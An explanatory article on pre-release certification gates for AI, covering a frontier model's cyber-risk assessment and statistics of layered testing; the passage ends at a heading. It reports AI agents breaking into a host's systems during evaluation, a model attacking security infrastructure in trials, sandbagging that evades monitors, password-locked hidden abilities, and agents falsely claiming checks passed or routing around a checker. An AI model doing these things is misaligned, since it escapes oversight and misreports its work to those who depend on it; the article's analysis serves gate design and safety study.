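# Certification gates before the release of AI systems, and what makes them credible

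## What a certification gate is

A certification gate is a checkpoint that an AI system must pass before release. A named person or organization compares evidence about the system with a stated criterion, then allows, restricts or refuses the release. Regulators have long used such checkpoints for drugs, aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants. The practice is newer and less settled in AI. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, run gates on their own products, and governments have started to add or propose others. How much anyone should rely on a pass depends on how the gate works.

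### One model at the gate

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was developing a model named Astra when new test results meant it could no longer rule out "Critical" hacking ability. It first disclosed this on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the higher of two danger levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for models that might enable severe harm. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, a first for any of its models, and judged Astra's safeguards strong enough for release. Safeguards are measures around or within a model that limit harmful use, such as refusals, filters and monitoring. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

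This gate, like any other, has five parts: the trigger, the evidence considered, the criterion for passing, the decision-maker, and the consequences of a pass or a fail.

OpenAI puts a new or updated deployment through the gate if the deployment could plausibly reach a danger threshold and no earlier safeguards report covers the resulting risk. This includes every frontier model the company plans to release, some agents it uses only in-house, and changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A Critical rating makes the gate apply earlier, because OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well as at release. In August the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider slowdown, including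 a two-week halt to some training. The company slowed down partly because agents running one of its hacking evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The evidence concerned both what Astra could do and how well its safeguards held. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine that a model must turn into working attacks. OpenAI discounted the score because Astra may have met these flaws in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. The expert-led trials carried more weight. Staff gave Astra a widely used browser's source code and a goal, but no hints. It built a working attack in 29 hours, although on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and needed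 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In tests by Irregular, an outside security lab, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one set up to resist intrusion. The Critical rating therefore rested on a judgment of mixed evidence rather than one decisive score. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

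The pass criterion has two steps. First, a model is classed as Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Second, a model at that level can still be released, but its safeguards must meet a higher standard and "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not quantify "sufficiently". The 2025 text set no safeguard standard for Critical models and only required the company to halt development until it had specified one. On 18 August, while Astra was still being assessed, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging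 Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. At least part of the criterion was therefore written during the assessment, which is a weakness because a developer that writes the standard late can write it to fit the model it has.

At OpenAI, a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. Leadership appoints the panel's members for one-year terms and may act without the panel, though the board can reverse a decision. Outside experts can advise but have no vote. For Astra, the panel made its recommendation and leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient.

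The model passed with restrictions. OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks. At launch, OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme named Daybreak Blue. If the panel had found the safeguards inadequate, it could have asked for more evaluation, or recommended stronger safeguards or different release conditions. The panel's listed findings do not include permanent refusal, so failing this gate mostly means delay and redesign.

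### Certification and its near relatives

NIST, the US standards agency, explains conformity assessment, which means showing that something meets its requirements, through four questions: how should the thing perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and what about next week? In a gate, the criterion defines how the system should perform, the evidence shows that it does, and the decider vouches for it. The trigger and the consequence make it a gate, because without them a certificate is information that a buyer may use or ignore.

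In strict usage, certification means that an independent third party attests that requirements are met. For example, the US government runs the Energy Star label programme for efficient appliances but relies on independent certifiers (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018, *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*). A test determines some characteristic of an object without judging whether the object meets requirements, so Irregular's count of 86 solved challenges is a test result, not a certification. In an audit, the auditor gathers documents and statements of fact and judges how far they show compliance, as when outside auditors check a developer's security controls.

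Registration puts a developer or a system on an official list, without a judgment that it is safe. A duty to notify the government of a large training run would be an example. In standards work, "registration" can also mean certification. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists "Certification/Registration" as one activity, attestation by a third party.

Licensing makes release unlawful without permission from the state. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out such a scheme for the largest AI projects, in which a regulator would have to approve large-scale training and, later, deployment. The US executive order of June 2026 asks developers for early access to some models but, as Tom's Hardware reported, creates no licensing requirement. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still calls the resulting system "de facto" licensing.

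*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), is an early official discussion of the choice between certification and licensing, now of historical interest. NTIA thought that a rigorous, independent voluntary scheme could help buyers and encourage competition over trustworthiness. It treated mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing, and considered it impractical to require it for every AI system because AI would end up in so many products. For high-risk foundation models (large models on which others build), some commenters strongly supported licensing or deep review, including OpenAI, which backed registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Opponents feared a "regulatory moat" around established companies, and one warned that a licence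 requirement could slow even the correction of errors in products already on sale. NTIA did not decide how to weigh these arguments.

A company's own release decision needs no outside permission. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and made general release depend on stronger safeguards. If a company also declares that its product meets stated requirements, that statement is called a supplier's declaration of conformity in standards vocabulary. OpenAI's decision on Astra is closest to this. It counts as a certification gate in a broad sense because it has a stated criterion and a named decider, although OpenAI certified itself.

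Carnahan and Phelps associate self-declaration with products whose failure would do little damage, or with markets that have suitable penalties or ways to remove bad products. Astra is not a low-damage product. Removal is also a weaker remedy than usual. Withdrawing a model can prevent further attacks, but OpenAI chose the dangers it tracks partly because their harms would be immediate or beyond repair.

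### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether it is fit for its real use. A certificate can obscure the difference. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a standard that is meant to ensure a coffee pot is electrically safe but covers only the cord. Even if the testing is done correctly, a pot can fully meet this standard and still have a dangerous heating element, because the standard covers too little for its purpose.

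After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gave models very hard hacking tasks and a shortcut: attacking the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried the shortcut in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. This is good verification of a narrow requirement, but validation has to address whether Astra will stay within bounds in millions of unscripted tasks. Six days after release, OpenAI amended the system card to state that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

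### False passes and false fails

A gate can pass a system that is too dangerous to release, which is a false pass, or refuse one that is safe enough, which is a false fail. Suppose that a gate gives each system a safety score *S* and passes it when *S* is at least a threshold *t*. The false pass rate is the probability that a dangerous system scores *t* or more, and the false fail rate is the probability that a safe system scores below *t*. Raising *t* can lower the false pass rate and raise the false fail rate, but it can't move either rate in the opposite direction.

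Some invented numbers make the trade visible. Ten dangerous systems and ninety safe ones arrive at a gate.

| Gate | Dangerous systems that pass | Safe systems that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 80 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| Pass mark of 90 | 1 of 10 | 27 of 90 |
| Better test, new pass mark | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 |

Moving the pass mark reduces one error but increases the other, because the scores of dangerous and safe systems overlap. A better test reduces that overlap, so a well-placed mark can reduce one error without increasing the other. How these error rates combine across successive checks is a separate problem.

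The same tradeoff applies to Astra's safeguards, which decide whether to answer a request rather than whether to release a model. On severe biological requests, OpenAI scored Astra's responses at 0.998 for safety, up from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On harmless biological requests, the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.989 to 0.978. In its more general chat tests, OpenAI found improvement on both measures, which suggests that Astra is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

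Scoring rules can also shift the balance, even when the pass mark stays the same. One of Astra's biology tests had 60 questions and a warning threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions, and a refusal can hide knowledge. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. The company used the adjusted score and, based on this and other results, treated Astra as "High" in biology, the lower danger level, as a precaution. It accepted a greater chance of needless safeguards to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous ability.

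False fails are easy to overlook because nobody sees the benefits that a refused system would have brought. Restricted releases give some idea of those lost benefits. Security staff often write a trial attack to confirm that a flaw is real and worth fixing first. OpenAI found that Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under ordinary access and 92% under the Daybreak Blue programme. A legitimate defender outside the programme loses nearly all of that help.

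### Model, product and organisation

A certificate must also specify what it covers. In AI, this could be, among other things, the model, meaning the trained system itself, or a product, which adds safeguards, tools and rules of access. For example, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Evidence about the model's abilities applies to both products, but evidence that one product's safeguards work doesn't apply to the other.

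Developers also release more products built on a model after it passes the gate. At the end of September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card for "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An always-on agent has more chances to help or do harm than a chat window does, so a pass for the model isn't enough to clear the agent. OpenAI's trigger allows for this on paper, since a significant change in deployment conditions can send an existing model back to the gate.

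Certification can also cover the organisation. Under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, a certifier examines how a company manages security, not what its products can do. Having or lacking that certificate therefore doesn't show whether a developer's model is dangerous. The developer's conduct still matters to a gate, because the developer guards the weights, runs the monitors and often produces the evidence. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, proposed to NTIA that certification before release cover information security and safety culture as well as technical safety.

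### Why general-purpose models are harder to certify

Carnahan and Phelps use a water pipe to illustrate a performance standard. The standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a method for testing a sample, and leaves the design to the maker. Such a standard is possible because a pipe has one known purpose. Nobody can list everything people will do with Astra, so nobody can write an equivalent standard for whether it is fit for use.

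OpenAI works around the problem by starting from harms instead of uses. Its framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. This limit makes the gate workable, but a pass covers only those areas. For instance, OpenAI handles political persuasion under other policies, so a pass is no evidence about that risk.

Even within a tracked field, a system's abilities are not enough to decide whether it should pass the gate. The skill that lets a defender confirm a security flaw also lets an attacker exploit it, so the criterion shifts towards who the user is and what they are trying to do. Users can also split a harmful project into steps that each look permissible, across several sessions or accounts. Unlike the strength of a pipe, a model's abilities can grow after release as people find better tools and prompts, so OpenAI treats any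 one-time measurement of them as a lower bound.

### What "credible" means

A gate is credible when an outsider has good reason to believe both that a pass makes serious harm less likely and that a dangerous system would have failed. A gate that improves every system a little but never stops one would meet only the first condition. The outsider must also have access to the reason. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) contrasts "institutional faith" with "verifiable evidence". Even competent testing can lack credibility if it is kept secret. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the US government had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a good result under it would mean.

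Astra's gate is more credible as a way to reduce harm than as a way to stop a dangerous model. OpenAI held the model back, strengthened its safeguards and published measurements of the improvement, though most of these come from its own tests and the public account summarises a fuller internal report. But the people who decided are also responsible for the company's commercial success, and they applied a criterion with no numerical threshold, so there is less reason to be confident that a dangerous model would have failed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that when testers instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This finding comes largely from tests that told the model to evade its monitors, and it does not show that Astra hides abilities unprompted. It hardly matters in cybersecurity, where Astra scored high enough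 to be rated Critical anyway. It matters more in AI research and advanced biological design, where OpenAI relied partly on low scores to conclude that Astra had not reached the next danger level.

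## How stages and pass or fail branches combine

Most certification gates have several checks in a row, and a system that fails one often gets another chance. To work out how often a dangerous system gets through, it helps to treat the gate as a state machine, which is a list of the states a system can be in and the moves the rules allow between them.

### States and permitted moves

A system at any stage of a gate can make up to five moves.

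| Move | When it applies | Where the system goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The evidence meets the stage's criterion | The next stage, or release after the last one |
| Return for repair | The evidence falls short, but the developer may be able to fix the problem | Back to this stage or an earlier one |
| Restricted release | The system meets the criterion only for some users or uses | Release under conditions |
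| Human review | The result is too close or unclear for a fixed rule | A person chooses one of the other moves |
| Refuse | The system cannot meet the criterion | Out of the process |

The rules forbid any move that isn't listed, such as skipping a stage or going straight from repair to release. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) describes a strict example from software development, an eight-phase method in which an AI agent does much of the work. The agent can advance only one phase at a time, and only if separate software approves its request. It can also go back and forth between criticising a design and simplifying it.

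Cost is one reason to put stages in a particular order. Suppose stage A costs *a* to run and stops a share *r* of the systems that reach it, while stage B costs *b* and stops a share *s*. Running A first costs *a* + (1 − *r*)*b* per system on average, and running B first costs *b* + (1 − *s*)*a*. A should go first if *a*/*r* is less than *b*/*s*, assuming the order doesn't change the shares. For example, an automated test that costs $1,000 and stops 10% of systems should come before an expert trial that costs $100,000 and stops 30%. That order costs an average of $91,000 per system, compared with $100,700 for the reverse.

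Severity can matter more than cost in deciding the order of checks. If a harm could occur between two stages, the check for it has to come before any exposure to that harm, even if the check is expensive. For the same reason, drug trials give a new drug to a few people before many. A check for a catastrophic ability also belongs early because refusing certification at that point makes the milder checks unnecessary.

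### Minimums and averages

A gate can require a minimum at every stage or combine the results into one score. A system that scores 100 for accuracy, 100 for privacy and 55 for resisting requests for help with weapons averages 85, so it would pass a gate that required an average of 80 but fail one that required 80 at each stage. Averaging makes sense when strength in one area compensates for weakness in another, but accurate answers about tax law don't offset help with a weapon.

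Moreira's method combines the two approaches. Its opening phase scores how well the developer and the AI understand the problem, using ten criteria worth 100 points in total, and requires 90. Two criteria are worth 15 points each, so a project that scores zero on one of them can't pass, but a project can still pass with zero on a 10-point criterion. A later gate requires that the design has changed by less than 15% since the previous version and that no critical flaws remain. Moreira relies on the requirement about critical flaws for safety, since a design can stop changing while it is still broken.

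Each minimum gives a safe system another chance to fail. If a gate has ten minimums and each independently fails 5% of safe systems, about 40% of safe systems will fail at least one.

### One gate before training and one before deployment

*Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal for licensing the largest AI projects, is a detailed design for a staged gate. It adapts the process that the US Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify new types of aircraft, and proposes a similar federal agency for AI. The process would cover any model whose developer plans to use more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train it. It would run from the first idea to monitoring after release, with several approval points, two of which are the main gates.

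The first stage comes before training, partly because someone could steal a dangerous model, or its developer could use it in-house, before anyone applied to release it. The developer submits the model's design and data, a training timetable, and details of its safety measures and data centre security. It must also predict what the model will be able to do at various checkpoints (versions saved partway through training). If a checkpoint's results fall outside the predicted range, the developer must revise its later predictions, and the regulator can tighten security or pause the training.

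While training continues, the regulator and the developer write the criterion for the second gate, which is a list of requirements for that particular model and the experiments planned to show that it meets each one. The developer runs the experiments after training, and the regulator repeats a sample of them with full access to the model. The model must meet every requirement, so this gate uses minimums, though the regulator's board also reviews the evidence as a whole.

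If the board can't verify that the model meets a requirement, it can ask for more experiments or arguments. If it decides that the current model can't meet the requirement, the developer can change the model or propose a narrower deployment. A changed model has to go through a large, representative sample of the tests again. A narrower deployment can remove the requirement, so developers may well prefer it. Approval comes with a list of permitted deployment conditions, and deploying the model under any others is illegal.

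*Certified Safe* identifies five main problems with putting this into practice:

- A company could deploy a model without approval, for example by secretly copying it for its own engineers, or by getting one model approved and then serving another.
- Nobody knows how to write a list of requirements that together guarantee a model is ready for release.
- Even with such a list, testers lack reliable experiments to show that a model meets each requirement.
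- The computing threshold goes out of date. *Certified Safe* projected that a model at the threshold's level of ability, which cost over $150 million to train in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028. A regulator would need a lower threshold to catch dangerous models that take less computing power, but a higher one to keep its workload manageable.
- The process could slow American developers enough to threaten the country's lead in AI.

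The gaps in requirements and experiments are the most serious for the gate's logic. If the list omits a danger, every stage that relies on the list will miss it.

### Three verdicts for business agents

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a simpler gate for AI agents that do business tasks, such as screening a bank's customers. The agent works through a set of test scenarios, and an AI model judges each response. If the agent passes at least 95% of the scenarios, the gate approves it. If it passes at least 80% but less than 95%, an authorized person must approve it before deployment. If it passes less than 80%, the gate blocks it.

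This pass rate is an average, so it has the weakness described above. The scheme lists safety rules that an agent must never break. For instance, a compliance agent must never tell customers that the bank has reported them for suspicious activity. But the verdict depends only on the overall pass rate, so an agent could break that rule in all four of the scenarios that test it, pass the other 96, and be approved. In Tuan and Sanyal's example from a Vietnamese bank, an agent on trial handled 27 customer cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank would be liable for a missed match, however many other customers the agent had handled well.

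Tuan and Sanyal tested ways of writing the scenarios, rather than the gate. They used four methods to generate 1,800 scenarios with a language model, covering finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. An AI judge then checked how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios covered. Their preferred method, which gives the model a structured map of an industry's rules, covered 48% of the requirements, compared with 33% for a method based on invented user types. Its lead over a plain prompt, which covered 41%, was not statistically significant, and it was no better at catching faults planted in agents.

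The pilot therefore gives no estimate of how many unsafe agents the gate would stop. Tuan and Sanyal call the 95% and 80% thresholds illustrative, and no agent in the pilot reached 95%. They also want the scenarios to cover 95% of the applicable rules, but their best method covered only about half of the rules, so for now an agent could get a perfect score without being tested on the rest.

The middle band adds another unknown, which is how often reviewers approve the dangerous systems sent to them. The false pass rate of a three-verdict gate is the share of dangerous systems that it approves outright, plus the share that it sends to review and the reviewer then approves. If a gate approves 5% of dangerous systems and sends 20% to a reviewer who lets half of them through, its false pass rate is 15%. Yang (2026) studied automated checks on AI agents' actions in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the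 Layer*, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted "send to a human" as a catch or a miss.

### Error rates across stages

Suppose 1,000 systems, 20 of them dangerous, arrive at a gate with three stages. Each stage catches 80% of the dangerous systems that reach it and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. A system that fails any stage is refused. The stages' errors are independent, so a mistake at one stage doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another.

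| | Dangerous systems still in | Safe systems still in |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 980 |
| After stage 1 | 4 | 931 |
| After stage 2 | 0.8 | 884.5 |
| After stage 3 | 0.16 | 840.2 |

The probability that a dangerous system passes all three stages is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. For 20 such systems, the expected number of false passes is 20 × 0.008 = 0.16, and about one batch of 1,000 in seven would include at least one dangerous system that passes. The probability that a safe system passes all three stages is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857, so about 840 of the 980 safe systems pass and about 140 fail. Each extra stage reduces false passes but increases false fails.

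### When stages miss the same systems

The result of this calculation depends mostly on independence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses similar arithmetic to explain the appeal of layered safety measures, and warns that correlated failures undermine that appeal. Ten measures that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they all fail for the same reason.

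In the example, suppose that all three stages miss the same dangerous systems. Stage 1 misses 4 of the 20 dangerous systems (20 × 0.2), and those 4 also pass the other stages. The gate therefore lets through 25 times as many dangerous systems as before. Stages 2 and 3 catch no dangerous systems, but they can still refuse about 91 safe ones.

Even a small overlap in what the stages miss can greatly increase the number of false passes. Suppose that one of the 20 dangerous systems always gets past every stage, perhaps because it can tell when it is being tested and behaves well. To keep each stage's overall catch rate at 80%, let the stages miss each of the other 19 independently with a probability of 3/19, or about 0.158. The expected number of false passes is then 1 + 19 × 0.158³, or about 1.07, nearly seven times the figure for full independence. Adding more stages of the same kind could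 never bring it below 1. Testers who measured each stage separately would find the same 80% in all of these cases, so they have to measure the stages together to detect the overlap.

Yang did this for checks on individual agent actions, such as deleting a database, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of them would have missed 1.1% together if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. One AI judge and a filter made of fixed rules together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Extra rules then cut the filter's own misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that groups of three AI judges had missed. A stage's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to a gate. Yang tested checks on single actions, not releases, and nobody was adapting attacks to beat them. The filter's advantage also shrank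 on an outside set of cases, where it missed more than half.

Using AI models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. An AI judge also tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge, and only small gains from using the two in sequence.

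The same risk arises when AI writes, reviews and attacks a piece of software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had AI coding agents write 48 versions of a program from one specification. The versions had substantial failures in common. Given this evidence, a release gate is likely to gain more from stages that work in different ways, such as automated tests, trials by human experts and inspections of the developer's records, than from a third AI judge.

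### What resubmission does

So far, each system has had only one attempt. Now suppose that a dangerous system has a 20% chance of passing a stage and its developer can resubmit it unchanged. The chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so it has about a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent, as they might be if each used a new random sample of questions. If the stage cannot detect the danger, the system passes the first time.

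The effect on the whole gate depends on where a failed system goes next. The table uses the same 1,000 systems, assuming that errors are independent and that no system is really repaired between attempts.

| Rule after a failure | Dangerous systems released | Safe systems refused |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 0.16 | 140 |
| Start again from stage 1, with up to three full attempts | 0.48 | 3 |
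| Retry only the failed stage, with up to three attempts at each | 2.3 | 0.4 |

Nearly all the safe systems that fail by bad luck pass on a second attempt, so banning second attempts would needlessly block them. Compared with making a system start over, letting it keep its earlier passes releases between two and three more safe systems, but it also releases almost five times as many dangerous ones as starting over would.

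One remedy is to count attempts and make the test stricter to allow for them. To keep a dangerous system's total chance of passing a stage at 20% over three attempts, its chance on each attempt must be about 7%, so the stage has to catch about 93% of dangerous systems per attempt instead of 80%. The count should also include attempts that developers make in private, which a regulator may never see.

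Fresh tests address the separate risk that a developer will fix the answers to known questions without fixing the system. *Certified Safe* suggests that the regulator build a private set of experiments and not reveal in advance which of the developer's experiments it will repeat.

A gate can also require the developer to state what went wrong and what has changed. In Moreira's method, if an AI agent's software fails its tests several times in a row and nobody has recorded a cause, the system blocks the next run. Recording a diagnosis resets the count. The rule stops blind retries, but a made-up diagnosis would presumably also reset the count. A release gate should therefore require the developer to show that the repair works on new tests. Tuan and Sanyal's scheme supports this by tying each certificate to an exact version of the agent's code and model, so that any change to either cancels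 the certificate.

### When a pass justifies release

A system that passes still has some probability *p* of being dangerous, compared with 1 in 50 before any testing. In the example with independent errors and no second attempts, 0.16 of the 840.4 systems that pass are dangerous, so *p* is about 1 in 5,250. If the stages all miss the same dangerous systems, and false fails remain independent, *p* is 4 out of 844.2, or about 1 in 211.

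Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a system and *H* the harm if it is dangerous. The expected value of release is *B* − *pH*, and the value of refusal is zero, so release is worthwhile only if *p* is less than *B*/*H*. Suppose the harm would be 1,000 times the benefit. A pass then justifies release if the stages are independent but not if they miss the same systems, even though the test reports could look identical in both cases.

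The same method can show when to restrict a release. If restrictions preserve 40% of the benefit but allow only 5% of the harm, a restricted release is worth 0.4*B* − 0.05*pH*. This is better than full release when *pH* is more than about 0.63*B* and better than refusal when *pH* is less than 8*B*, so restricted release is the best choice across a wide range of risks.

The numbers are hard to estimate. US rules for commercial space launches limit the expected number of casualties from certain hazards to 0.0001, but *Certified Safe* finds no reliable way to make such estimates for most AI risks. The release rule is still useful because it shows which assumptions a release depends on. It also shows how a developer's judgment could go wrong. The developer collects much of *B* while other people bear most of *H*, so a developer that counts only its own losses will release too readily.

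### Evidence gates and ticked boxes

These calculations assume that each stage performs its check. The first versions of Moreira's software enforced the order of the phases, but they checked only that an AI agent had marked each requirement as done. One phase required a table showing which parts of a design the agent had criticised and on what grounds. In the early projects that Moreira recovered, the table was almost always missing, although the agent had marked the requirement as met.

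Moreira replaced some of the boxes with two stricter kinds of requirement. For an artifact criterion, the software does not advance until a particular document exists and has some content. For a witness criterion, a separate program has to record an event, such as a successful test run, so the agent can no longer simply declare that its tests have passed.

Both have limits. The software can't judge quality, so a document with no substance still passes. Tests can also pass when the code is faulty. In one project, 62 tests passed even though one of the safety checks in the code could never be triggered. In 4 of the 12 projects in Moreira's main experiment, the watching program failed to register successful test runs and wrongly blocked the agent. The agents got past it by feeding it the output of real test runs, and they said so, but the program would also have accepted invented output. Moreira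 concludes that even honest users learn to go around a gate that refuses finished work and offers no legitimate way forward.

The software's version for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, could not enforce most of the checks by running them outside the model. By Moreira's account, the model simply generated a statement that it had met the requirements, and Moreira withdrew that version in May 2026. This is a single observation by the method's inventor, without a controlled comparison, and none of the projects shows that the method produces better software.

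The distinction carries over to the release of AI models. If a developer only tells a regulator that it has tested a model for weapons knowledge, the regulator has to take its word. If the developer has to submit the report, the regulator can see whether the work looks serious. Watching or repeating the tests is stronger, provided the regulator can confirm that the tested model is the one released. *Certified Safe* describes this confirmation as an unsolved problem, because a developer could submit a model that hides its abilities unless the user enters a password.

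## How much testing a pass requires

The calculations above treated each stage's error rates as known. In practice, testers have to infer from a limited number of trials how often the system would fail over millions of uses. The rarer failures have to be, the more trials testers need, and some required failure rates are too low for any practical test to verify.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose that a system fails on a share *p* of its tasks and that every trial is independent of the others. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, so it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

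*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the answer is close to 3/*n*.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

The 5% is an upper limit on how often a system that fails more than 1% of the time would complete 300 trials without a failure. A system that completes them does not necessarily have a 95% chance of a failure rate below 1%, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before the test.

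The same bound applies when testers look for a dangerous ability. If a model attempts a hacking task ten times and never succeeds, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

Requiring zero failures also means rejecting many good systems. A system that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 6,000. Allowing one failure makes good systems more likely to pass, but the tester then needs about 470 trials instead of 300 to support the same 1% limit.

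The right limit on the failure rate depends on how much people will use the system. A model that handles 100 million requests a day and fails on one in a million still fails 100 times a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are usable instructions for a weapon.

### A score and its lower bound

Most gates allow some failures and set a minimum score. If a system passes 95 of 100 trials, its true pass rate could easily be a few points higher or lower. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors. For a score *s* from *n* trials, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

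[*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95 out of 100, this gives a 95% interval of roughly 89% to 98%.

Whoever sets a "95% pass" criterion must therefore specify whether it applies to the score or to the lower end of the interval. Tuan and Sanyal's gate for business agents applies it to the score. With 100 scenarios, an agent whose true pass rate is 93% would have a 29% chance of approval. If the lower end has to reach 95%, the agent must pass all 100, since even 99 gives a lower end of 94.6%. With 1,000 scenarios, 964 passes are enough. The stricter criterion makes it less likely that an agent is approved by luck, but it is only practical if the developer can run a large test.

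### Testing until the answer is clear

Running a fixed number of trials wastes effort when the result is obvious early. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets a tester look at the results after every trial and stop once they are clear enough. The tester first defines a good system and a bad one, for example with failure rates of 10% and 20%. The tester also chooses α, the chance of failing the good system (say, 5%), and β, the chance of passing the bad one (say, 10%).

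The tester then keeps a running total of how much better the results fit the bad system than the good one. A failure is twice as likely from the bad system, so it adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69. A success is slightly less likely from the bad system, so it adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.12. The system passes if the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), which is −2.25, and fails if it rises to ln((1 − β)/α), which is 2.89. On a graph of failures against trials, these limits form two parallel stopping lines.

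| Trials so far | Pass if failures are at most | Fail if failures are at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 7 |
| 50 | 4 | 11 |
| 100 | 11 | 19 |

Between the lines, the result is inconclusive and testing continues. By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 54 trials on average for either the good or the bad system, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. A system with a failure rate between the two takes more trials, up to about 80 on average. Money or time may run out while the result is still inconclusive, so the gate also needs a rule for that case.

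In a release gate, β is the false pass rate. If a false pass would do far more harm than a false fail, β should be lower than the false fail rate. In this example, the shortest possible pass takes 20 clean trials when β is 10% and 59 when it is 0.1%.

### Stopping when the score looks good

Wald's stopping lines account for checking the score after every trial, but an ordinary pass mark doesn't. If a gate requires a score of at least 95% on a test of 100 trials, a system with a true pass rate of 90% has about a 6% chance of passing when the score is checked only at the end. If the tester checks the score after every 20 trials during the test and stops the first time it is at least 95%, that chance rises to about 45%.

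Most of the increase comes from the first check, because a lucky 19 out of 20 is much easier to get than a lucky 95 out of 100. Each later check gives the system another chance. Requiring a lower confidence bound of 95% instead of a score of 95% makes a lucky early pass less likely, but it doesn't solve the problem, because an ordinary confidence interval's stated error rate holds only for one planned check.

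This is resubmission on a smaller scale, and it can happen without intent to cheat. To prevent it, the people running the gate can fix the number of trials in advance or use stopping rules designed for repeated checks of the results. Either way, the count has to include trials from abandoned runs.

### AgentAssay's deployment gate

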